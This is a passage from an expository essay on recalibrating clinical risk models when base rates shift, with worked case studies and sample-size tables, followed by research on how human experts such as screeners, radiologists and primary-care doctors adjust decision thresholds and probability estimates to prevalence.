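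A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets*, link low slopes to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its source data and exaggerates the differences between patients. Analysts often estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1. A positive intercept then means the predictions are too low overall, and a negative one means they are too high. Many analysts also report the ratio of observed to predicted events.

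| Old probability | *a* = 0.8, *b* = 1 | *a* = 0, *b* = 0.6 | *a* = −0.7, *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 9% | 33% |
| 10% | 20% | 21% | 33% |
| 50% | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 79% | 33% |

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 1, recalibration multiplies every patient's odds by 2.2. A slope of 0.6 pulls the probabilities towards 50%, and a slope of 0 gives everyone the same probability, like Model C in the clinic.

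The base-rate correction is the case in which *b* = 1 and *a* is the logarithm of the target prior odds divided by the source prior odds. For the fall from 20% to 2%, *a* is −2.5. With labels, the analyst can estimate *a* directly instead of deriving it from an assumption of label shift. A treatment that halved every patient's odds of dying would cause a concept shift, but changing *a* would still correct for it exactly, because the treatment multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor.

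Analysts can replace more or less of the old model:

1. Change *a* alone and keep *b* at 1.
2. Change both *a* and *b*. This assumes that the predictors keep their relative importance, as *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* explains.
3. Revise the weights of individual predictors, or add new predictors.
4. Refit the whole model on the new data.

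Updates further down the list can correct more kinds of error, but they need more labels and keep less of the information from the source data. Like the base-rate correction, changing *a* and *b* cannot improve the AUROC as long as *b* is positive. It also cannot make the probabilities right for every kind of patient. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* calls a correct intercept and slope "weak" calibration. "Strong" calibration requires the right probability for every combination of predictor values. It is unattainable in practice, but revising the predictors' weights can bring a model closer to it.

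### From a simple shift to a distorted scale

The following table shows how five clinical models performed in a new setting.

| Model predicts | AUROC in source | AUROC in target | Slope in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of children in hospital | about 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| Coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Pneumonia after injury | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Infection in children with cancer | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
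| Diabetic foot ulcers | 0.84 | 0.61 | −0.03 |

The model of child deaths, developed in Malawi for children admitted with pneumonia, came close to needing only a new intercept. Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in-hospital child mortality*, applied the model to 30,343 children in 20 Kenyan hospitals. The intercept was 0.81, so the odds of death were roughly double what the model predicted. The AUROC was unchanged and the slope was near 1, as would be expected under label shift.

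Ogero and colleagues updated the intercept and slope with admissions from 2014 to 2018, then tested the result on 20,326 children admitted to the same hospitals from 2019 to 2021. The intercept had moved to 0.13 and the slope to 1.08. The later children were sicker (24% had a severe lack of oxygen, compared with 13% before), and the AUROC fell to 0.75. Ogero and colleagues conclude that the updated model was still not perfectly calibrated and could be harmful. That seems harsh, since a predicted risk of 10% would be off by only about one percentage point. But the drift shows that hospitals need to keep checking calibration.

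Kawasaki disease inflames children's blood vessels and can cause aneurysms, or bulges, in the arteries of the heart. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a model in Suzhou, where 2.4% of 2,334 patients had medium or giant aneurysms. They tested it in Fuzhou, where 9.7% of 443 patients did, and it predicted nearly five times as many aneurysms as there were.

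Oversampling during training is a likelier cause of this error than the difference in incidence, which the researchers blame. A model moved to a hospital with more aneurysms should predict too few, not too many. Because aneurysms were so rare, the researchers oversampled them until they made up 49% of the training data, and that became the model's source base rate. Even among Suzhou patients held back from training, the model predicted over 18 times too many aneurysms.

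The odds correction estimates that a raw probability of 50% should become about 2.5% in Suzhou and 10% in Fuzhou. If Fuzhou had instead received a version already corrected for Suzhou, it would have had to multiply every child's odds by 4.4.

Updating the intercept in Fuzhou made the number of predicted aneurysms match the number observed, but this was guaranteed because the researchers fitted and tested the intercept on the same 443 children. The slope stayed at about 0.7, and predicted risks above 20% were still too high. The Brier score improved from 0.241 to 0.089, but predicting the local base rate of 9.7% for every child would score 0.088. The updated model might still be of some use, since the researchers found that it would improve decisions at thresholds between 7% and 22%.

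The pneumonia model had a more serious problem with its slope. Its developers used data from 9,721 trauma patients in Memphis, Tennessee. *A recalibrated prediction model can identify level-1 trauma patients at risk* (Kobes, Terpstra and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on 809 patients in Utrecht. It predicted an average risk of 6.4%, but 10.6% of them developed pneumonia.

An intercept update can raise the average predicted risk to 10.6%, but it can't correct a slope of 0.63. If the model predicts a 1% risk for one patient and a 50% risk for another, their predicted odds differ by a factor of 99. With a slope of 0.63, the true factor is about 18. Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies both patients' odds by the same number, so the ratio stays at 99.

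Much of the difference in the average may have come from a change in the definition of an event. The Memphis model predicts pneumonia in patients on ventilators, whereas Kobes and colleagues counted all pneumonia that began in hospital. When only pneumonia in patients on ventilators is counted, 6.2% of the Utrecht patients had it, almost exactly the predicted average. An intercept update would adjust for this change in definition without revealing it.

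Kobes and colleagues also refitted the model's weights, which improved calibration on the patients they used for the refit. But replacing the old weights meant estimating some effects from very few patients. In Memphis, emergency abdominal surgery multiplied the odds of pneumonia by 6.5. In Utrecht, the estimate was 0.42, with a wide 95% interval (0.09 to 1.58) because only 26 patients had the operation. The refit could not estimate the effect of a penetrating injury at all, since none of the 23 patients with one developed pneumonia.

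### Recalibrating on the wrong data

Archer, Koshiaris and colleagues (2022), in *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model for falls*, used very large samples to recalibrate a model, but the labels came from the source domain. The model estimates the risk that a fall will lead to hospital admission or death. They built it from the records of 1.8 million patients in English general practices that used one brand of records software, and tested it on 3.8 million patients in practices that used another.

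The model's ten-year predictions were poorly calibrated even in the source data, so Archer and colleagues recalibrated them there. This fixed the calibration in the source data but made the under-prediction in the target data slightly worse. The target data had 68% more falls than the original model predicted and 84% more than the recalibrated model predicted. The ranking was good throughout, with an AUROC-like measure of 0.83.

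Archer and colleagues found the failure surprising because the two populations seemed alike, and they suspect that the practices recorded falls differently. The recorded frequency of falls did differ, at 3.5% of patients in the source data and 5.4% in the target data, although follow-up was only slightly longer in the target data. Even an intercept taken from the target data would have to be specific to the prediction period, because the same model predicted about six times too many falls over one year.

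### When the slope falls to zero

He, Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Comparative screening performance and multicenter validation of novel inflammatory biomarkers*, built a model to identify foot ulcers among hospital patients with diabetes. In the source hospital, 16.7% of 962 patients had an ulcer. In the target hospital, 34.0% of 600 did, and the calibration slope was −0.03 with an intercept of −0.68. Recalibrating with these values would give every patient roughly the local base rate. A patient whose old probability was 5% would get 35%, and one whose old probability was 95% would get 32%.

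At the threshold chosen in the source hospital, the model flagged 66% of the target patients with ulcers and 62% of those without. He et al. attribute the poor calibration mainly to differences in prevalence and patient mix, and recommend a local intercept update. But a change in prevalence alone would not have changed the slope or the AUROC, and a new intercept cannot restore the lost relationship between predicted risk and ulcers.

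The predictors were related to ulcers differently in the two hospitals. A history of smoking multiplied the odds of an ulcer by 24 in the source hospital and by 0.58 in the target. Another predictor, a blood measure of inflammation, seems to have detected infected ulcers rather than a tendency to develop ulcers, and severe infections were more common in the source hospital. A team with these results needs new predictors, or at least new weights, before recalibration can help.

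Phillips, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Individual participant data validation of the PICNICC prediction model for febrile neutropenia*, tried to recalibrate a model with a similar problem. The model predicts infection in children with cancer who have a fever and few white blood cells, so that doctors can send low-risk children home. In seven new datasets, its average calibration slope was 0.03. Two ways of adjusting the intercept to the local infection rate made almost no difference. When the researchers also corrected the slope, the model put only 2% of cases below the 10% risk that counted as low, so it identified very few children who could go home. The model did poorly because some of its predictors did not carry over to the new data. For example, a higher haemoglobin level had predicted infection in the original data but had no effect when the researchers re-estimated the weights.

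### How much calibration varies by place

Testing a model at one hospital gives little idea of how well it will perform at the next. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data*, measured how performance varied between countries, using data on 7,435 women with breast cancer from eight countries. They built a mortality model from seven countries' data, tested it in the eighth, and repeated this until they had tested in every country.

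| Baseline death rate used | Average slope | Range expected in a new country | Chance of good performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other countries | 0.99 | 0.41 to 1.58 | 22% |
| Estimated in the country itself | 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 67% |

The chance of good performance is the probability that a new country would have a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 and an AUROC-like measure of at least 0.7. Without any local data, the average slope was almost perfect, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Estimating the baseline locally, which is equivalent to an intercept update, removed most of the variation. This slope compares death rates over time, so a wrong baseline can distort it, whereas changing *a* in logistic recalibration has no such effect on *b*.

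Snell and colleagues also examined a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, using 12 studies with about 10,000 patients. With an average intercept, the number of predicted clots in a new population could be from 59% too low to 154% too high. Borrowing the intercept from the study with the most similar prevalence narrowed the range to between 38% too low and 53% too high. With a locally estimated intercept, the model predicted 5% to 14% too many clots. Knowing roughly how common the disease is therefore helped, but it couldn't fully replace local labels. Under all three approaches, the slope could still fall between about 0.6 and 1.4, so many places would need to change *b* as well.

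Some models stay much better calibrated in new settings. *External validation of PREDICT Breast v3.1 for overall survival in international cohorts* tested an online tool for women with early breast cancer on national data and found calibration slopes of 1.01 among 221,636 patients in the Netherlands and 1.05 among 84,928 in Sweden, with intercepts of 0.13 and 0.04. By contrast, *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* found average slopes as low as 0.32.

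Good calibration in a whole population can hide errors within age groups, as in the earlier example of heart attacks in a city. Riley and colleagues describe a test of the Framingham score, which estimates the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, on 1.1 million British women. The score predicted only 3% too many cases overall, but its predictions were too high for women aged 40 to 64 and too low for those aged 70 to 74. Because the overall error was so small, updating the intercept would have barely changed the predictions.

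### When decisions change the base rate

People use risk models to prevent the outcomes the models predict. If they succeed, the base rate falls, and a correct model can appear to overestimate risk.

Suppose a hospital's model estimates a 40% risk of infection for 100 surgical patients and a 5% risk for another 900. Both estimates are correct for patients who receive no preventive drug, so without the drug there would be 85 infections. The hospital gives the drug to everyone with an estimated risk of at least 35%. The drug halves their risk, so 65 infections occur.

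| Group | Risk without the drug | Observed risk | After updating *a* | After updating *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 high-risk patients | 40% | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| 900 low-risk patients | 5% | 5% | 3.6% | 5% |

If an analyst recalibrated the model because it predicted 85 infections and the hospital observed 65, the number of infections would return to 85. Updating *a* alone gives both groups a wrong probability, while updating *a* and *b* reproduces the hospital's records perfectly. Either update puts the high-risk group below 35%, so the hospital would stop giving that group the drug.

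Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, examined this problem with simulated patients. They focused on models that predict what will happen without treatment, which doctors need to know when deciding whether to treat. An intercept update can account for treatment if doctors allocate it at random and it changes everyone's odds by the same factor. In practice, doctors tend to treat the patients at highest risk, so the errors are concentrated among those patients.

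An analyst can leave treated patients out of the test, but if they were at higher risk, the remaining patients are not representative. Pajouheshnia and colleagues recommend weighting each untreated patient by one divided by the estimated probability of going untreated. The few high-risk patients who went untreated then also represent the many who were treated. In their simulations, this worked when treatment was random or moderately related to risk. It failed when an unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome, or when some kinds of patient were always treated. The hospital in the example has this last problem because all its high-risk patients get the drug.

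A model can instead predict risk under current care, as Archer and colleagues' falls model does. Observed outcomes are then the right labels, but the predictions go out of date when care changes, and a low prediction may mean only that the current treatment is working.

American courts have a similar problem with pretrial risk tools, which estimate whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), Koepke and Robinson argue that bail reform changes these outcomes. Courts that send text-message reminders, for example, can expect fewer missed hearings. A tool built on records from before the reform will then make what Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions", which overstate the risk, and judges may detain people whom the reform has made safe to release.

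New labels would solve only part of this problem. Reminders presumably help people who forget their court dates more than people who intend to flee, so one constant would not suit everyone. Courts also can't observe whether detained people would have returned, so if judges detain nearly everyone with a high score, there will be few outcomes for checking whether high scores still mean high risk.

### How many outcome events are needed

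The precision of a recalibration depends mainly on the number of outcome events, such as deaths or infections, rather than the number of patients. When the outcome is rare and the predictions vary little, the standard error of *a* is about one divided by the square root of the number of events. The table gives the corresponding 95% margin of error for the odds and the number of patients needed to observe that many events.

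| Events | Margin of error in the odds | Patients at a base rate of 10% | Patients at 1% | Patients at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | factor of 1.9 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | factor of 1.2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 400 | factor of 1.1 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 |

Models whose predictions vary widely need somewhat more labels, and estimating the slope is harder still. Perry, Vandenberghe and colleagues (2022), in *The psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC) for young people with psychosis*, re-estimated both the intercept and the slope of a British model in Switzerland and Spain. They had 558 Swiss patients, about 106 with the outcome, and 466 Spanish patients, about 65 with it. They expected standard errors of 0.14 and 0.15 for the slope, a margin of error of nearly 0.3 in either direction. With that much uncertainty, a site could not reliably distinguish a slope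 of 0.75 from the ideal slope of 1.

Riley and colleagues report an older rule that a validation study needs at least 100 events, and a later proposal to raise this to 200 for assessing calibration. They cite a review of 78 validation studies published in 2010, 46% of which had fewer than 100 events. More recently, researchers have calculated the number for each model from the precision they want, and the results differ greatly. Archer and colleagues calculated that they needed 708 falls among 12,000 patients to estimate the slope with a 95% interval 0.2 wide. The calculated requirement for the Kawasaki model was only 33 aneurysms. Fuzhou had 43, but the interval for the slope still ran from 0.35 to 1.09, so the data were consistent with both a nearly useless scale and a good one.

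Recalibration and validation also need separate events. If an analyst uses the same patients for both, as the Kawasaki and pneumonia researchers did, the updated model will look better than it is. Ogero and colleagues had enough data to use separate sets, with 2,458 deaths for the update and 1,948 for the test.

For a rare outcome, a single hospital may have to wait years for enough events. At a base rate of 0.1%, the 708 events that Archer and colleagues wanted would require about 700,000 patients. With a few dozen events, it is usually safer to change only *a*, because a badly estimated slope can add more error than it removes. Hospitals can also pool their labels if the model goes wrong in the same way at each of them, or take the base rate from a disease registry if label shift is plausible. With any of these options, a hospital still can't tell whether the highest predictions are right.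 The shortage of events is more severe for rare misbehaviour in AI models, where the base rate may be far below 0.1%.

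## How experts' thresholds move with the frequency of cases

Human experts also work in settings with different base rates. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America, three or four are likely to have it. Cancer is much more common among women whose first scan looked suspicious. A radiologist who moves from one group to the other has the same eyesight and training, but should need a different amount of evidence before reporting a tumour. Psychologists study such decisions with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people can tell cases apart and how readily they report a target.

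### The ideal criterion

Each case gives an observer some evidence, such as how closely a shadow on an X-ray resembles a tumour. The evidence is stronger on average when the target is present, but it varies enough that the distributions for cases with and without the target overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is *d′*, a measure of discrimination. Psychologists call *d′* sensitivity, a word that means something different for medical tests. If both distributions are bell curves of the same width, a *d′* of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92.

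The observer reports a target when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds a criterion. If correct answers cost nothing, the criterion with the lowest expected cost at base rate *b* is:

ideal criterion = (1 − *b*) / *b* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal criterion is a likelihood ratio of 1 at a base rate of 50% and 99 at a base rate of 1%. At either base rate, evidence that just meets the criterion makes the probability of a target 50%. Raising the criterion therefore has the same effect on decisions as correcting the odds. Someone using a model can correct its probabilities and keep the old threshold, but someone judging the raw evidence has to move the threshold.

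Suppose an airport screener with a *d′* of 2 checks 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a weapon.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Ideal criterion | Weapons missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 90 | 5 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 56 | 158 |
| 99 | 1 | 16 | 1,571 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 5,564 |

If a missed weapon were no worse than a needless search, the screener should miss 90% of the weapons. Under the same assumption, the same screener should miss only 16% at a base rate of 50%. A higher miss rate at a lower base rate is therefore not in itself a mistake.

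The shift is an error if the new criterion is wrong for the actual base rate and the harm of a miss relative to a needless search. Missing 90 weapons is a serious error if each miss is as bad as 1,000 needless searches. A screener can also have the wrong base rate in mind or adjust too little. If the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, the screener should multiply the criterion by 99, whatever the relative harm is, as long as it stays the same.

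### More misses when targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage screening experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, as Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

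*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. Each compared a base rate of 40% to 60% with a lower one of 1% to 30%, most often 2% to 5%. At the lower base rate, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations more conservative (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), so people were less willing to report a target. Discrimination did not change significantly. The shift in criterion grew by about half a standard deviation for every additional ten percentage points between the two base rates.

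The average shift may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished, and because Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. They expect 95% of future studies to find a shift between 0.1 and 3.5 standard deviations, all in the conservative direction, so it is much more certain that the effect exists than how large it is.

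Whether these shifts are too large depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30–40% or more. An ideal observer who treated the two errors as equally bad and missed 10% of targets at a base rate of 50% would miss 45% at a base rate of 5% and 59% at 2%. By that standard, many participants adjusted too little. In cancer screening, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, the same miss rates could be much too high.

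People take consequences into account to some extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found that unequal rewards helped participants detect rare targets, but that frequency had the stronger influence when the two conflicted.

An overall base rate can also hide very rare kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A screening programme could therefore have a good average detection rate and still miss most cases of an unusual cancer.

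### Widening the category

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports a shift in the opposite direction. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants for whom the share stayed at 50% did not change their answers.

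The widening persisted when Levari and colleagues told participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when the researchers asked for consistent answers and offered $10 to the five most consistent people. When blue dots became more common, participants narrowed the category. In other experiments, participants judged more faces to be threatening as threatening faces became rare, and rejected more of the ethically ambiguous research proposals as unethical ones became rare.

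If both kinds of error are equally bad, the ideal criterion in signal detection theory rises from 1 to about 16 when the base rate falls from 50% to 6%, so by that standard the participants moved in the wrong direction. But the standard is hard to apply here because, as Levari and colleagues point out, questions such as "Is this dot blue?" have no objectively correct answer. They still count the widening as a mistake because some concepts, such as a felony or a tumour, should stay the same however often examples occur.

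### Whether feedback decides the direction

Levari and colleagues did not tell participants whether their answers were right, whereas many studies of the low-prevalence effect did. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether this difference explains the opposite results. They analysed answers from 51 people who judged blue and purple dots both with and without feedback after each answer. In each condition, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after 200 of 600 trials. After the fall, people called fewer dots blue when they received feedback and more dots blue when they did not.

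The proposed explanation is that people without feedback try to keep their share of "blue" answers constant, while people with feedback try to keep their two kinds of mistake balanced. Suppose an observer with a *d′* of 2 keeps a criterion of 1 while the share of blue dots falls from 50% to 10%. Her share of "blue" answers falls from 50% to 23%. Without feedback, she can't tell whether blue dots have become rarer or she has become too strict, so she may start saying "blue" more often. With feedback, she sees that her mistakes, which used to be evenly split, now include about nine false alarms for every miss. She can restore the balance by saying "blue" less often.

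In this example, balancing the two kinds of mistake would raise the criterion to about 4, but minimising the total number of mistakes would raise it to 9, which is the ideal when both kinds are equally bad. People who use feedback to balance their mistakes would move the criterion in the right direction but stop too soon.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) repeated the test with medical images and experts. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The analysis included 25 novices, who had a short training session, and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. Each person classified 360 images with feedback and 360 without. In both conditions, blast cells made up 50% of the first 120 images and 20% of the rest, and nobody told the participants about the change.

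The next table gives the average criterion on psychologists' usual scale, where 0 is neutral and positive numbers are conservative. The criterion on this scale is the logarithm of the likelihood-ratio criterion, divided by *d′*.

| Group | Feedback, 50% | Feedback, 20% | No feedback, 50% | No feedback, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | −0.04 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Experts | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

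With feedback, both groups became more conservative when blast cells became rarer, but without it, neither group's criterion changed significantly. The small decreases are in the direction Levari and colleagues found, but could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

With feedback, the experts' criterion shifted less than half as much as the novices'. Lyu and colleagues suggest that experience may have steadied the experts' judgement, but better discrimination could also explain the difference. The more clearly a person can tell cases apart, the less the criterion has to move on this scale, and the experts had a *d′* of about 1.6, compared with about 0.6 for the novices. If the frequency of cases falls from 50% to 20%, the criterion should move by about 0.9 for the experts and 2.2 for the novices. Both groups therefore made between a quarter and a third of the ideal adjustment. Expressed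 as a likelihood ratio, the criterion rose by a factor of about 1.5 in both groups, when it should have risen by a factor of 4.

Feedback therefore reversed the direction of the shift for coloured dots, but for blast cells it determined only whether there was a shift. In visual search, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each trial made the conservative shift larger by about one standard deviation (95% interval 0.1 to 1.9). That estimate comes mostly from comparing different experiments, which may also differ in other ways. Summaries of performance after each block of trials had no clear effect, but all the evidence on them comes from one publication.

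Feedback may matter mainly because it reveals the base rate. The 2025 study cites earlier work in which experts became more conservative without feedback because they knew the base rate, either from the researchers or from their own clinics. People seem to widen a category only when they don't know the base rate and the category's boundaries are unclear. Someone searching bags for guns knows what a gun looks like, and is less likely to conclude from a run of bags without guns that they are being too strict.

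For an expert in a new hospital, failing to adjust may be a bigger problem than either kind of shift. If nobody tells her that the base rate has changed and she rarely learns which of her judgements were correct, she may keep her old criterion, like a model that nobody has recalibrated.

### How one set of cases affects the next

In the blast-cell study, novices also carried a criterion over from one set of cases to another. Those who did the feedback condition first had a conservative criterion by the end of it, when 20% of the images showed blast cells. Their criterion then averaged 0.89 on images without feedback, half of which showed blast cells. Novices who started without feedback had a nearly neutral criterion of 0.04 on the same mix of images.

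In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) studied this carry-over on a larger scale. Through a phone app, 803 people classified pictures of skin lesions as either melanoma (a skin cancer) or harmless moles. Each block had 80 pictures, either 20% or 50% of them melanomas, and gave feedback after every answer or not at all. People could return over six days, which produced 2,080 usable pairs of consecutive blocks.

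A block with feedback and 20% melanomas made people less willing to report melanoma in their next block, whatever kind of block that was. A block with feedback and 50% melanomas made them more willing. These effects were small to moderate, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next block, and discrimination hardly changed.

The effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and Wolfe found no sign that it faded with time between blocks, even when they were on different days. He compares it to learning a fact. His results give reason to doubt, at least when new cases come without feedback, that people base their criterion on the last few dozen cases, as earlier research had suggested. If they did, a carried-over criterion would be harmless within an hour. But both blocks always involved the same task, and only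 one participant identified as a dermatologist, so it is uncertain how long a hospital's base rate would affect a specialist who leaves.

Training often uses many positive cases and immediate feedback, while the job has few positive cases and little feedback. Given Wolfe's results, trainees could carry the criterion they learned in training into the job. This could help or harm, depending on how serious misses are relative to false alarms. A screener who trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous bags would find more weapons than one who had adjusted fully to the airport, but would also stop many more innocent passengers.

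Some researchers have used the carry-over deliberately. In a baggage experiment that Chen and Howe describe, participants searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target, and received no feedback. The researchers inserted ten sets of 40 bags in which half the bags contained targets and participants received feedback after each answer. The miss rate on the original bags fell to the same level as on the inserted bags. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven remedies that improved detection of rare targets, but it also increased false alarms.

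Chen and Howe tested a similar remedy for breast screening. In the usual Australian system, two radiologists read every scan. In the proposed system, only one would, and the time saved would go to reading extra images that always contain a target. In experiments with simple shapes standing in for tumours, the extra images increased the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their discrimination did not convincingly improve. In the first experiment, they searched for 23 seconds before deciding that an image had no target, compared with 14 seconds under the usual system.

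Two other studies, of cervical-cancer screeners and airport staff, did find better discrimination after sets with many targets. In general, though, these remedies mainly move the criterion. They are useful if people are too conservative given the consequences of misses and false alarms, but a hospital has to decide first whether they are.

### What doctors think the probabilities are

A criterion shows when people act, but not what probability they have in mind. A doctor who overestimates the chance of a disease might still report it rarely if she wants strong evidence first. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) directly asked 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care to estimate probabilities. About half were doctors still in training.

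The survey described four patients:

- A 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough and shortness of breath, who might have pneumonia.
- A 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors, who is due for a mammogram.
- A 43-year-old woman with unusual chest pain but no risk factors, who might have cardiac ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart.
- A 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain, who might have a urinary tract infection.

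The respondents estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Morgan and colleagues compared these estimates with ranges from published research. The table gives the median estimate, with the published range in brackets.

| Disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
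| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

Every median estimate was too high. Morgan and colleagues summarise the overestimates as 2 to 10 times the correct figure, but some were larger, such as the median estimate for breast cancer before the mammogram, which was about 20 times too high. The errors could affect treatment, since 78% of respondents would treat the woman with chest pain for ischaemia after a positive stress test, although her chance of having it would be at most 11%.

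A respondent's estimate after a test can be wrong because they started from the wrong probability or because they gave the test too much or too little weight. Morgan and colleagues separated these errors by dividing each respondent's odds after the test by their odds before it, which gives the likelihood ratio the respondent implicitly used. The median ratio was 9 for a positive urine culture, which is the correct value, and 21 for a positive stress test, for which the correct value is between 2 and 2.7.

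The odds formula shows how much each error matters. The next table corrects one error at a time, using the medians for a positive result.

| Disease | Respondents' estimate | With the correct likelihood ratio | With the correct starting probability | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 95% | 91% | 62–78% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 50% | 41–63% | 8–12% | 3–9% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 70% | 18–23% | 18–49% | 2–11% |
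| Urinary tract infection | 80% | 69% | 0–8.3% | 0–8.3% |

For breast cancer and urinary tract infection, nearly all the error was already in the respondents' estimates before the test. Giving them the right base rate would correct most of it, while teaching them to interpret a mammogram correctly would barely change their answers. For ischaemia, exaggerating what a positive stress test means contributed at least as much to the error as the estimate before the test. Respondents also gave too little weight to negative mammograms, and their median estimate after one was still 5%.

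Another question supplied all the necessary numbers. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. Respondents estimated the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. Their median answer was 95%, which would be right if half of the people tested were ill. The correct answer is 2%, because false positives far outnumber true positives at such a low base rate. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

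In the mammogram scenario, the respondents' main mistake seems to have been using the wrong base rate, rather than base-rate neglect. They had to supply the base rate themselves, and their median answer of 50% is roughly what follows from their own starting estimate of 5%.

### Whether training with sicker patients explains the overestimates

Morgan and colleagues suggest that the respondents' experience may have contributed to their high estimates. Many were trainees or doctors at academic hospitals, where disease is more common than in ordinary primary care. If they learned from hospital patients how often a cough means pneumonia, their estimates could be right for the hospital but too high for primary care. This would be the same error a model makes when its source base rate is not corrected. The survey did not measure how common the diseases were where each respondent trained or worked,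 so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

Experience in a sicker population doesn't explain some of the results well. It should distort the starting probability but not the likelihood ratio, so it can't explain the misreading of stress tests. It also can't explain the answer to the question that stated the base rate. Fully qualified doctors, with a median of about a decade in practice, gave estimates similar to trainees'. Their estimates were closer to the evidence on breast cancer (2% before the test, compared with 5% for trainees) but slightly further from it on pneumonia.

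Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, put similar questions to 414 family physicians in Istanbul. The physicians had an average of 17 years' experience, but their median estimates were also too high in every scenario. Before any test, they gave a woman due for breast screening a 10% chance of cancer, when the correct figure was about 0.2%. They also answered 95% to the question that stated the base rate.

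This makes it less likely that working in a hospital is the whole explanation, but it does not rule out a lasting effect of training, because the Istanbul doctors may have trained in hospitals too. Doctors may also remember the diagnoses they missed better than the many healthy patients they saw, or may give a high number to express caution. Some may not think in probabilities at all, and one of Morgan and colleagues' participants said that estimating them "isn't how you do medicine".

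Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by giving the same scenarios to doctors who trained in places with different, known base rates, then repeating the questions after the doctors move. If it is right, the doctors' starting estimates should match the base rate where they trained and adjust slowly after the move, while the weight they give to test results should stay the same.

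## Whether forecasters stay calibrated in an unfamiliar field

Like the doctors who overestimated disease, forecasters need to know how common an event is and how to turn a feeling of certainty into a number. Knowledge of how often things happen is specific to a field, but a person who has learned what "80% sure" feels like might be able to use that skill in any field.

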